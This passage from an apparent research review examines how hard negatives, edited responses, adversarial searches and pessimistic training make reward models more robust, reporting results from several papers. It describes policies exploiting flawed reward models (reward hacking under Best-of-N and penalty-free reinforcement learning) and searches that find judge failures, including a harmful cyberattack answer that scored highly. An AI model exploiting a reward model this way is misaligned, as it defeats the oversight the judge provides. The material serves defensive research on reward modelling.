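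The training runs all started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model but differed in batch size and in the rule for cutting the text. The table shows the largest gain over the untrained judge at any point in training.

| Batch size and cutting rule | Gain on RewardBench 2, points | Gain on its mathematical part, points |
|---|---|---|
| 8, cuts anywhere | +1.0 | +9.6 |
| 16, cuts anywhere | +6.7 | +10.7 |
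| 32, cuts anywhere | +7.7 | +16.1 |
| 32, cuts only between sentences | +0.8 | +4.6 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to how hard the negatives are. Cutting anywhere leaves many neighbouring pieces of the same page in a batch, so a negative often shares its topic, notation and style with the true continuation. The rule that preserves sentences discards many pieces, and the rest come from more scattered pages. Fan and colleagues attribute its smaller gain to these easier negatives.

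If that explanation is right, the two papers' results are consistent. Text from elsewhere was useful as a negative when it came from nearby, and nearly useless when it came from an unrelated page or belonged to an unrelated image.

However, the cutting rule changes more than the negatives. When a prompt stops mid-sentence, the true continuation has to finish that sentence, which gives the judge a grammatical clue that is absent when every cut falls between sentences. The rule also changes which text is kept for training. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the prompts and true continuations fixed and drawing the negatives once from the same page and once from other pages.

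Batch size is also an imperfect measure of the effect of negatives. With a fixed amount of text, going from 8 to 32 pieces per batch gives each prompt 31 negatives instead of seven, but also cuts the number of training updates to a quarter. The gains still grew, which fits Ma and Collins's result that more negatives make an estimate more precise, though a larger batch may also be more likely to contain neighbours from the same page.

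Every score in the table is inflated, because the best point on the training curve was chosen using the same test that supplied the reported score. Starting scores also vary, because each judge begins with a randomly initialised scoring layer. Across five such starts, the untrained judges averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 30%. A peak gain of one point is therefore little evidence that training helped, but a gain of 7.7 points is harder to dismiss.

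Fan and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and used an untrained judge, one with a random scoring layer, as a control. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter policy solved 26.8% of MATH, a collection of competition problems. It solved 39.9% after training with rewards from the untrained judge and 42.0% with rewards from the judge trained on web text. About 13 of the 15 points gained therefore required no learning from the negatives. Across two policies and two sets of problems, rewards from the trained judge always led to higher scores than rewards from the untrained one, by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

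They also found that training a judge on web text first helped it gain more from curated preference pairs, though less than ordinary instruction training did. After further training on a mixture of these pairs, the base Llama model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the judge already trained on web text gained about 10, and the version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions gained 13.1.

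Li and colleagues, several of whom also wrote this paper, cite it as a NeurIPS 2026 publication. The figures here are from the March 2026 preprint.

### How many edits, and which ones

The two-feature example in the theory section suggests that a judge learns less from pairs with large, obvious differences than from pairs with small ones. Li and colleagues varied the size of the difference in one experiment. They made the rejected captions by changing one, three or all of the colour, number, size and spatial words in each of 21,521 captions. Changing all of them meant an average of 13.6 changes per caption. The images and chosen captions stayed the same.

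| Changes per rejected caption | Accuracy on pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, general part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| 13.6 on average | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 54.7% |

The training task became much easier, but the overall scores on each test stayed within 0.8 points of one another. The theory accounts for this if changing a second colour word moves the features in much the same direction as changing the first. The difference vector for the pair then gets longer but points the same way, so a linear judge ends up with similar relative weights. Captions from other images were so uninformative because a judge could reject them by topic alone, and changing more colour words does not make that possible. On VL-RewardBench, a second test of judges of image-related responses,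 the score for the general part fell by eight points with the heaviest editing, but that part has only 181 pairs, so the fall represents about 15 pairs.

The order of the negatives had as little effect as the number of changes. Presenting them from easy to hard, or from hard to easy, moved the score on Multimodal RewardBench by at most 1.4 points.

The choice of edits used in training can affect a judge's abilities without showing up in a general score. Li and colleagues ranked edited pairs by how much each edit lowered the image-caption match score given by CLIP, an older model. They trained one judge on the quarter with the smallest drops and another on the quarter with the largest, 15,000 pairs each. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that they use to compare judges, the small-drop judge scored 59.7% and the large-drop judge 60.3%. On the part of VL-RewardBench about hallucination,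 meaning statements that the image does not support, the small-drop judge scored 72.0% and the large-drop judge 78.4%. The small-drop judge was better at reasoning, scoring 63.4% to the other's 56.8%.

The hallucination gap is nearly three standard errors on 749 pairs. The reasoning gap is less certain because that part has only 317 pairs. With the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, the judge trained on edits that CLIP detected did better on hallucination again, 76.5% to 72.1%, but this time it also led by 1.6 points on the five categories.

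The split shows that the choice of edits changes what a judge learns, but it is hard to tell which property of the edits was responsible. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point, so CLIP's score did not change, and the quarter with the smallest drops came from those pairs. One judge therefore learned partly from edits late in long captions, and its edits were not necessarily subtler than the others.

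An edit also gives the judge no information about features it leaves unchanged. Changing a colour word keeps a caption the same length, so that pair doesn't show whether long or short captions are better. The trained judges were still sensitive to length. The 2B judge scored 99.8% on the length-sensitive safety and bias pairs, while the 8B judge, trained on the same kinds of edits, scored 18.7%. In repeated runs of a simplified version, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the 2B judge and +0.44 for the 8B one. How the judge weighs length depends on the edits that shorten captions, the comparisons between captions of different images in a batch, and the features of the underlying model.

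How much of the model is trained also affects the value of negatives. With frozen models and 15,000 pairs, judges trained on edited captions scored 57.4% to 58.4% on the five categories, compared with 54.4% for RLAIF-V, a public collection of model responses labeled by AI feedback. When Li and colleagues trained all the language layers on the same RLAIF-V pairs, the score rose to 61.3%. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and chosen responses, and the edited captions contain more than twice as much text, so comparing their scores doesn't show which kind of negative is better.

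### Learning to recognise the author

The largest effect in the preprint came when Li and colleagues kept the human captions as the chosen responses but paired each with a caption that the policy had written for the same image. These negatives are on topic, fluent, and contain the policy's real mistakes, so a developer might expect them to be excellent hard negatives.

The resulting judge scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 68.2% for the same recipe with edited captions. This is far below chance, so the judge had learned something consistent but wrong for the test, and reversing all its choices would have given 64%. The researchers conclude that it had learned to tell a human author from a model. Models wrote both responses in each test pair, and the one that looked more human was usually worse. The experiment doesn't establish which signs of authorship the judge used, such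 as phrasing or length.

A second judge was trained on pairs in which the chosen response was the policy's own caption and the rejected one was an edited copy of it. It scored 68.9%, about the same as the judge trained on human captions and their edits. Model-written text therefore did harm only when the chosen and rejected responses had different authors, so that authorship coincided with the labels.

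Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *StoryAlign*, where they wanted a reward model that shares readers' taste in stories. They found that existing reward models tended to favour stories by language models over stories by people. In preliminary experiments, they tried training on pairs of human and model stories, but training converged rapidly and the results were disappointing. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of story. Their explanation fits the vanishing gradients described in the theory section, because once a judge can tell whether a person or a model wrote a story, further pairs hardly change it. As a preliminary observation, this supports the much clearer measurement on captions but could not replace it.

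They replaced most of the direct contrast between human and model stories with other pairs:

| Method | Chosen story | Rejected story | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | A human story with more readers | A similar human story with fewer readers | about 6,000 |
| Restricted rewriting | A human story | A model's rewrite with a limited change, such as a new ending | about 30,000 |
| Guided continuation | A model's continuation, written with access to the human one | A model's continuation, written without it | about 10,000 |
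| Model labels | The better of two model stories, according to a language model | The other story | the remainder of about 100,000 |

Guided continuation best controls for authorship, because language models write both continuations. Restricted rewriting is riskier because only the rejected story contains model-written text, so a judge could learn to detect where that text begins. Xia and colleagues checked 20 pairs for each of these two methods to confirm that the chosen story was better. Even if all 20 pairs for a method were right, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

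On their own test, where a judge has to find the best of four stories, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and trained on the new pairs was right 75.0% of the time. Qwen3 without that training scored 53.5% as a judge, and GPT-4o, the best existing model, scored 66.3%. The training evidently taught the model a good deal about the preferences in this test. But these scores compare finished systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the authorship shortcut rather than simply from training on 100,000 pairs of stories.

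### The policy's own errors

A policy's captions can supply useful negatives if the chosen response comes from the same policy. Li and colleagues had reason to try this because judges trained on edits did poorly at picking the best of a policy's captions. They added copies of captions, each with a planted error, to the policy's candidates. Every judge scored the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap in scores was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the usual spread among the candidates for an image, so ordinary differences between captions could easily outweigh an error.

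They also tried edits that left a caption true. The 2B judge preferred the original in 51.2% of these pairs, so it had not simply learned to score edited text lower. The 8B judge preferred the original in only 29.1%, and its training does not obviously explain this bias toward edited captions.

For the new judge, the policy produced 16 candidates per prompt, and automatic checks marked each one right or wrong. For mathematical and exam questions, the check compared the answer with the known one. For captions, it used CHAIR, a metric that checks a fixed list of object types for any that the caption mentions but the image lacks. The researchers then trained the 2B judge on 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong response to the same prompt.

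The table shows how often the selected caption mentioned at least one absent object, averaged over two policies and two sets of 500 images.

| Caption selected | Mentions an absent object |
|---|---|
| By the judge trained on human against policy captions | 42.2% |
| By the 8B judge trained on edits | 39.6% |
| At random | 39.0% |
| None (the policy's single most direct answer) | 37.1% |
| By the judge trained on the policy's checked responses | 32.0% |
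| Best of the 16 | 7.6% |

The new judge improved on the policy's direct answer by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the gain perfect selection would have given. When the researchers left one of the two image sets out of training, the improvement on that set was 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9).

On VL-RewardBench the same judge scored 61.5%, compared with 66.9% (2B) and 68.2% (8B) for the judges trained on edits. It scored lower even on the hallucination section, with 68.8% compared with 76.9% for the 2B judge used in the caption tests. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark pairs contrast responses from other models, with errors that annotators chose, while the new judge had learned to separate one policy's successes from its failures. This case alone is not enough to show whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in general.

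The experiment is weaker evidence for training on a policy's own errors than it appears from the scores. The researchers used CHAIR both to label the caption pairs and to measure the result, so a judge that favours vaguer captions or ones that mention fewer objects would do well without being more truthful overall. They acknowledge showing only that mentions of absent objects fell, not that the captions were more accurate in general or kept their detail. The experiment also changed the chosen responses, not just the rejected ones, by replacing human captions with the policy's own successes. Mathematical and exam questions made up 70% of the pairs, so the lower benchmark score may be partly due to what the new data left out.

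A result with the 4B model suggests that the drop in benchmark score is avoidable. A judge trained only on 2,400 checked pairs scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench. A judge trained on edits alone scored 68.0%, and one trained on edits and then on the same checked pairs scored 69.0%. Training on edits first made no difference at 2B, where the judge scored 61.5% after training on the checked pairs with or without it.

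The researchers repeated the procedure with an image generator and an object detector that checks its images. On 160 difficult prompts with twelve images each, an 8B judge trained on checked images picked a correct one 5.4 points more often than random choice did (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Judges trained on planted edits to image prompts gained 2.5 points. The detector again supplied both the training labels and the final measurement.

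### Failures missing from robot data

In their ICML position paper *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots are unreliable because their training data contain too few failures. These models watch a video of a robot and score how well it carries out a written instruction. Public datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, since robots usually learn by imitation and researchers filter failures out. Producing failures on a robot also takes time and may break something, whereas a language model can generate a bad answer in seconds.

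Tian and colleagues compared three such reward models with people's scores for real robot videos. On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. The robot was getting closer to the end of the task, which in successful demonstrations always means that the attempt is going well.

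One of the three, ReWind, did have negatives, made by shuffling or otherwise altering recordings of successful attempts. The model is trained to give scores that rise from 0 to 1 over the course of a normal recording and stay near 0 throughout an altered one. This teaches it to recognize progress, but no reordering of a successful recording shows a lid striking a bowl, because no frame contains the collision.

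The comparison does not show that a lack of failed attempts in the training data caused the poor results. The three models differ in design and data, and complicated tasks are harder to judge. One model, GVL, prompts GPT-5 to assess the video and has no separate training on robot demonstrations, so a shortage of failures in such datasets can explain its errors only indirectly. Another, Dopamine, learned from automatically constructed estimates of progress, which may have caused its errors even if the data include failures.

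Tian and colleagues came closer to changing only the negatives in a further test with GVL, where they added examples of failure to its instructions and left the model unchanged. They tried written descriptions of typical failures, then the same descriptions with videos of real failures, and finally videos with a reward for each moment. They report that real failure videos improved agreement with people over written descriptions alone and led to fewer high scores for bad behaviour.

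The descriptions came from people's comments on attempts at the test tasks. GVL therefore received hints about what tends to go wrong in each task, and the improvement may not carry over to a task whose failures nobody has described. The test also measures what a large model can do with examples in its prompt, not what a reward model learns from failures in its training data. To measure the latter, someone would have to train the same reward model with and without the failure videos and test both versions on tasks absent from the training data.

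## Experiments with targeted edits and searched-for failures

A developer can add examples of failures that are missing from a judge's training data, either by editing a response to make it worse in a single respect or by searching for responses that an existing judge scores wrongly.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model do the editing. Their method, CROME, enlarges an existing set of preference pairs in four steps:

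- Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, reads a question with its two answers and names five attributes that should decide between answers to it, such as accuracy or clarity. For each attribute, it lists what would raise or lower it in an answer.
- The model rewrites the chosen answer to make it worse on one attribute and the rejected answer to make it better on one, and repeats this for all five. The original chosen answer should beat its degraded versions, and the upgraded versions should beat the original rejected answer.
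- The researchers also put two answers to the same question under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie.
- A language model checks the edits, and a reward model trained only on the original pairs removes examples that are too easy for it. An edited pair stays if this model gives the wrong order a probability above 0.2. A tie stays if the model favours either answer with a probability above 0.7.

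For the question about the Moon, the model might name accuracy as an attribute and change "27 days" to "27 hours". The same pair could then appear under a question about a dripping tap, labelled as a tie.

The loss for a tie with score gap Δ is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. A judge's score can be split into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that depends on how well the response fits the question. Neither Moon answer fits the question about the tap, so the tie mainly pushes together the parts that depend on the response alone. This would remove a preference for long answers regardless of the question, even if the developer didn't know about it in advance, but a preference for length among relevant answers could survive. Srivastava and colleagues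 similarly write that the ties teach a judge to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant.

Rewriting in both directions also makes the authorship shortcut less reliable, because Gemini's version is the rejected answer after a degradation and the chosen one after an upgrade. The protection is only partial, since the filters may remove more pairs of one kind than the other.

### How much the edited pairs helped

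The researchers expanded about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into a training set about 3.5 times as big. They compared CROME with training on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers to other questions. RRM's training set was similar in size, so comparing CROME with RRM comes close to comparing edits with easy negatives. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for judges that read both answers together and for reward models that score each answer separately.

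| Base model and kind of judge | Original pairs | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, both together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both together | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separately | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, both together | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, separately | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

CROME led overall in every row, but it did worse than RRM on difficult conversational pairs in three of the six. The 9B reward model in the second row, for example, scored 10.9 points higher than RRM on safety but 3.3 points lower on those pairs. The 9B results are averages of three training runs, and CROME's average scores varied by less than 0.3 points between runs. The results for the other models come from a single training run each.

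These gains did not appear on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where the 9B judge that reads both answers scored 74.0% with CROME, 75.2% with RRM and 74.6% with the original pairs. On reWordBench, which alters RewardBench pairs in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces, the same judges scored 72.7%, 64.7% and 60.0%, respectively. (The test's data were not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description.) The held-out pairs probably contain the same shortcuts as the training pairs, so relying on shortcuts doesn't lower a judge's score on them.

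When the researchers replaced Gemini as the editor with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, the lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge. But the drop suggests that a good part of the original lead depended on the editor's knowledge or the precision of its edits.

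In Best-of-N selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selections to those of the ordinary judge about twice as often as the reverse, at every N from 4 to 32. On WildGuardTest, a set of safety prompts, a larger N led to more harmful responses with every judge, though CROME's added pairs slowed the increase. As N rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response went from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary judge and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

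To find out which pairs were responsible, Srivastava and colleagues trained one judge on the original and edited pairs without ties, and others with different kinds of tie added. One kind paired an answer with its paraphrase. Another paired the chosen answer with a version of the rejected answer, rewritten to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. Judges trained with any kind of tie did better than the one trained without. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and ties with matched content gave the best results on reWordBench.

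All these variants kept the edited pairs, so the experiment shows that the ties helped but not how much the edits helped. The comparison with RRM doesn't show this either, because the two methods differ in their ties and chosen answers as well as their negatives. Isolating the effect of the edits would require a control judge trained on only the original pairs and the ties.

### An edit that changes too much

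An example from the paper's appendix shows how hard it is to change only one attribute. The question asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the chosen answer lists greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. To make this answer less accurate, the model replaced the statement that the gases trap heat with a claim that they "make the sky brighter", and also wrote that global warming has one major cause. The edit keeps the topic, the table and roughly the same length, much like the 27-hours answer.

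The edit for clarity is less precise. The model deleted the sentence about trapped heat, a phrase linking land use to warming, and an example about cleared forests. These deletions removed about a quarter of the words, so the degraded answer is also shorter and less complete. The language model that checked the edits accepted this one, although it was instructed to reject any edit that affected other attributes. A judge can rank this pair correctly by choosing the longer answer.

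The deleted example was also wrong. It claimed that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but cleared land generally reflects more because forests are dark. The edit removed an error, so the label trains the judge to prefer the version that contains it. No stylistic check would catch this, because the error was in the answer that the procedure assumed to be good.

One pair like this among 200,000 does little harm, and some other edits have the opposite effect. For example, the edit that made the same answer less concise added repetition, so the rejected version is the longer one. A regular pattern would be harmful, for instance if the model usually lowered clarity by deleting explanations and rarely lowered any attribute by adding text.

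Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing one feature of an answer can change others, and they give this as a reason for also placing edited pairs under unrelated questions. Under an unrelated question, the original answer about global warming and its shortened version count as a tie, which discourages a general preference for longer answers. They reject paraphrases as the main source of ties because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, and they concede that their content-matching rewrites are imperfect matches.

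Their theorem, however, assumes that every edit changes one attribute and leaves all shortcut features alone. The shortcut features then cancel within each edited pair, as the word counts did in Smith and Eisner's swapped sentences, and a judge can recover the true importance of each attribute with an error that barely depends on the number of shortcut features. The clarity edit violates this assumption, as would a caption edit that always made the text clumsier or a planted code bug that always left the same trace.

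### Edits that measure a judge instead of training it

A developer can also use edits without labeling the edited text. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find which existing pairs a reward model ranks by superficial features, then reduces the influence of those pairs. Fixed rules edit the chosen response by stripping headings and bullet points, shortening redundant text, replacing confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and deleting repetition. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same.

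Let m be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and m′ the gap after an edit. The pair's sensitivity s is the average of |m − m′| over its edits, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected response score higher. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. If removing the bullet points lowers the chosen response's score to 2.7, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.7 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If removing them lowers the score to 0.5, the ranking flips and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The first 5% of training is ordinary. After that, the method keeps recalculating the weights because the reward model changes as it trains.

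Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3 pairs, with and without the weights. RM-Bench, one of their tests, has an easy part where the better answer is also more elaborate in style, and a hard part where the worse answer is.

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy part | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
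| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

Each comparison used the same prompts and responses, so the gains come from the weights. On the hard part, where guessing would score 50%, the weights brought the 4B model from being misled by style up to chance, and the 8B model slightly above it. Either much of the models' reliance on style remained, or they had too little other information to judge by.

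Recalculating the weights repeatedly during training was the only schedule that improved on ordinary training, and more frequent recalculation helped more. With ordinary training, the 4B model scored 69.0% overall on RM-Bench. With weights calculated once before training, when the scoring layer has not yet learned a shortcut that the edits could reveal, it scored 66.4%. With weights calculated once after the first 5% of training, it scored 67.7%.

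In another ablation, the researchers also trained on the edited responses, labeling each one as better than the original rejected response. This lowered the overall RM-Bench score from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when the added loss had more weight. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. The result is also weak evidence against CROME, because CROME's edits change quality and are contrasted with their own originals, while these edits are supposed to leave quality unchanged.

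DynaCF's edits can also be imperfect. An edited conversational response passes the check if at least 55% of its words or word pieces overlap with the original. The threshold is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and edits in both must also keep all numbers. A shortened conversational answer can therefore pass after losing real content. If a good judge then gives it a lower score, DynaCF treats the drop as a sign of a shortcut and reduces the weight of a sound pair. This doesn't create a false label, but the judge learns less from answers that are good because of their detail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that edits may remove useful information and that their method tests only the chosen response, although the rejected one can contain shortcuts too.

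Changing the weights on training pairs cannot add a distinction that the pairs lack, so a judge trained with DynaCF on negatives about boiling water would not learn from them how long a month is.

### People looking for failures

Edits and rules reflect their designer's idea of what might go wrong, while a search looks for whatever the judge gets wrong. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt at such a search by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, some using a tool that helped them alter passages, and the team added the successful attempts to the training data.

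After this training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Performance on ordinary samples did not change. The gain in robustness was against the kinds of attack the team had used in training. In a follow-up post later that year, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a classifier in which no one could find a failure.

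Twenty minutes of human work per example is also too much for training sets with tens of thousands of pairs. Later projects have used language models to do the search.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, looks for bad responses that score too high and good ones that score too low. For the bad ones, they first train a policy on the preference data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the search picks the token t with the highest value of

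r(x, yt) + α log π(t | x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response so far, r the reward model, π the policy and α a constant. The first term steers the text towards a high score and the second keeps it fluent. Reward models learn to score complete responses, so the score of an unfinished one is only a rough guide. For the good responses, the policy learns from the correct labels and the search aims for low scores.

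A response counts as a failure if its score reverses the intended ranking. A bad response that scores higher than the original chosen one is added to the training data as a new negative for that chosen response. A good response that scores too low is added as the chosen response in a pair with the original rejected one. Pathmanathan and Huang search only around the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They then train a new reward model on the expanded data.

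No person labels these responses. The method relies on the policy to produce the intended kind, and the researchers checked samples with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4. Some of the responses are garbled. One refusal, full of misspellings and stray capitals, scored −1.2, while a fluent answer that helped with a cyberattack scored 2.1. A safety judge should rank the refusal higher, but it could also learn to associate garbled text with good responses. The search also finds bad responses with misspellings, which discourages that association if misspelled good and bad responses are about equally common.

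The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The paper describes adding 5% more data, but the reported training sets grew by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs and from 73,907 to 81,297. Adding two new pairs for every selected pair would produce that increase. Either nearly every search succeeded, which doesn't fit the incomplete success reported for bad responses, or the figures are planned sizes rather than actual ones.

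To test the new reward models, the researchers had a language model alter chosen responses by adding needless words or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models or RRM, which used eight times the original amount of data, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. Three of the four alterations match the paper's descriptions of failures its search had found, so the test stays close to the training examples.

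Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each set, those drops amount to three pairs and nine. But the new examples worked only when mixed with ordinary pairs, which a reward model needs in order to keep what it learned from them. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the finished BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

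The search's own contribution remains uncertain, because the new pairs are failures but also come from different policies and increase the total number of pairs. A control with the same number of unguided responses from the two policies would separate these effects.

The search is also limited to responses that can be built from a policy's five most probable tokens. When the researchers allowed ten or more, they found more bad responses with high scores, but the text became less readable, so they kept the limit at five. They concede that no search through text can list every failure, and they do not claim general robustness. For stronger guarantees, they suggest working on a model's internal representations, where one point may represent many wordings.

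### Training against a policy that exploits the judge

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without labels for failures altogether. Their method, PET, takes a finished reward model and repeatedly lets a policy exploit it through Best-of-N. Training minimises

average of [r(x, y_best) − r(x, y_ref)] + β × (loss on the preference pairs),

where y_best is the response that the current reward model scores highest among N samples, and y_ref is an ordinary response from a reference model. The first term lowers the score of whatever wins the selection. The second term resists where human comparisons support the high score. If nothing in the data supports it, the score falls.

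The winning response serves as a negative whether or not it is bad, so many winners must be false negatives. Xu and colleagues accept this to get a cautious reward model that gives high scores only where the data support them. The constant β sets how cautious the model can be before its scores start to contradict the data.

The PET experiments used 1-billion-parameter models and summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the reward model picked the best of N model-written summaries, and a larger language model compared that pick with a human-written summary. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the reward model's pick.

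| Samples (N) | Ordinary reward model | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

(The original table's caption labels these figures as results for IMDB film reviews, but the paper's introduction and a later table show that they are for the summaries.) The lead shrinks from ten points at 16 samples to under three at 128. Results with the ordinary reward model did not get worse with more samples, so Best-of-N had not yet exploited that model badly enough to reveal PET's main benefit.

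Reinforcement learning did reveal it. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, because a policy that moves far away tends to find responses the reward model overrates. Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without this penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Win rate without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

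Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model became almost useless, while the one trained on PET's reached 40.8%. That is hardly better than the 40.2% the ordinary model reached with the penalty, so on this task PET mostly served as a substitute for the penalty. PET had a clearer advantage on IMDB, where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the researchers could measure the true reward. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

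PET's results suggest that a search can protect a judge against failures beyond the searcher's reach. During PET's training, the search picked the best of 64 samples, which can change a policy's distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. The policy later trained without the penalty reached a divergence of 114 from the reference model and still wrote good summaries, so the protection extended far beyond the responses that the search could have found. The paper's theorem guarantees less, because it covers only Best-of-N policies whose responses the preference data represent well, and it assumes that the model can express the true reward.

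## Experiments with wrong reasoning steps and planted errors

A search for responses that a judge overrates may also turn up responses that deserve their high scores. In mathematics and programming, developers can usually catch these by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code, so they can look for harder negatives without becoming less sure that the negatives are wrong.

### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

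In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a process reward model, a judge that scores each step of a chain of reasoning rather than the final answer alone. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in the main phase of the work, stopped at the first negative one.

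The researchers expected little benefit from labels on solutions with obvious mistakes, so they mostly showed labelers what they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current judge scored highly but whose final answers didn't match the answer key. The judge must have overrated at least one step in each of these solutions, and the labeler's task was to find it. The main phase had ten rounds. In each, the researchers sampled new solutions, ranked them with the latest judge, collected labels and retrained the judge on all the labels gathered so far.

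The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When the final judge picked one of many sampled solutions for each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its picks were correct. The answer key was enough to tell whether a solution was wrong, but people still had to find the mistake. Labelers saw the correct final answer. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of the screening questions.

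Collecting human labels twice would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues tested the selection rule in a simulation. They used their finished judge in place of human labelers and trained smaller judges on its labels. A small selector judge first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. For comparison, they trained other judges on solutions drawn at random. They estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to the results that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

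Since the same judge labeled both sets, differences between labelers can't explain the gain. But the selected solutions were more convincing, and a fixed majority of them had wrong answers. A third set, with 80% wrong answers but solutions chosen at random, would show how much of the gain came from choosing convincing solutions. The judge trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the top 200 of 1,000 solutions are too much alike. Retraining the selector during the simulation made the process unstable, and the resulting judges were no better. The researchers could not find the cause of the instability. The simulation therefore supports the selection rule but not the repeated retraining the researchers used with human labelers.

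### Judges that accept too many steps

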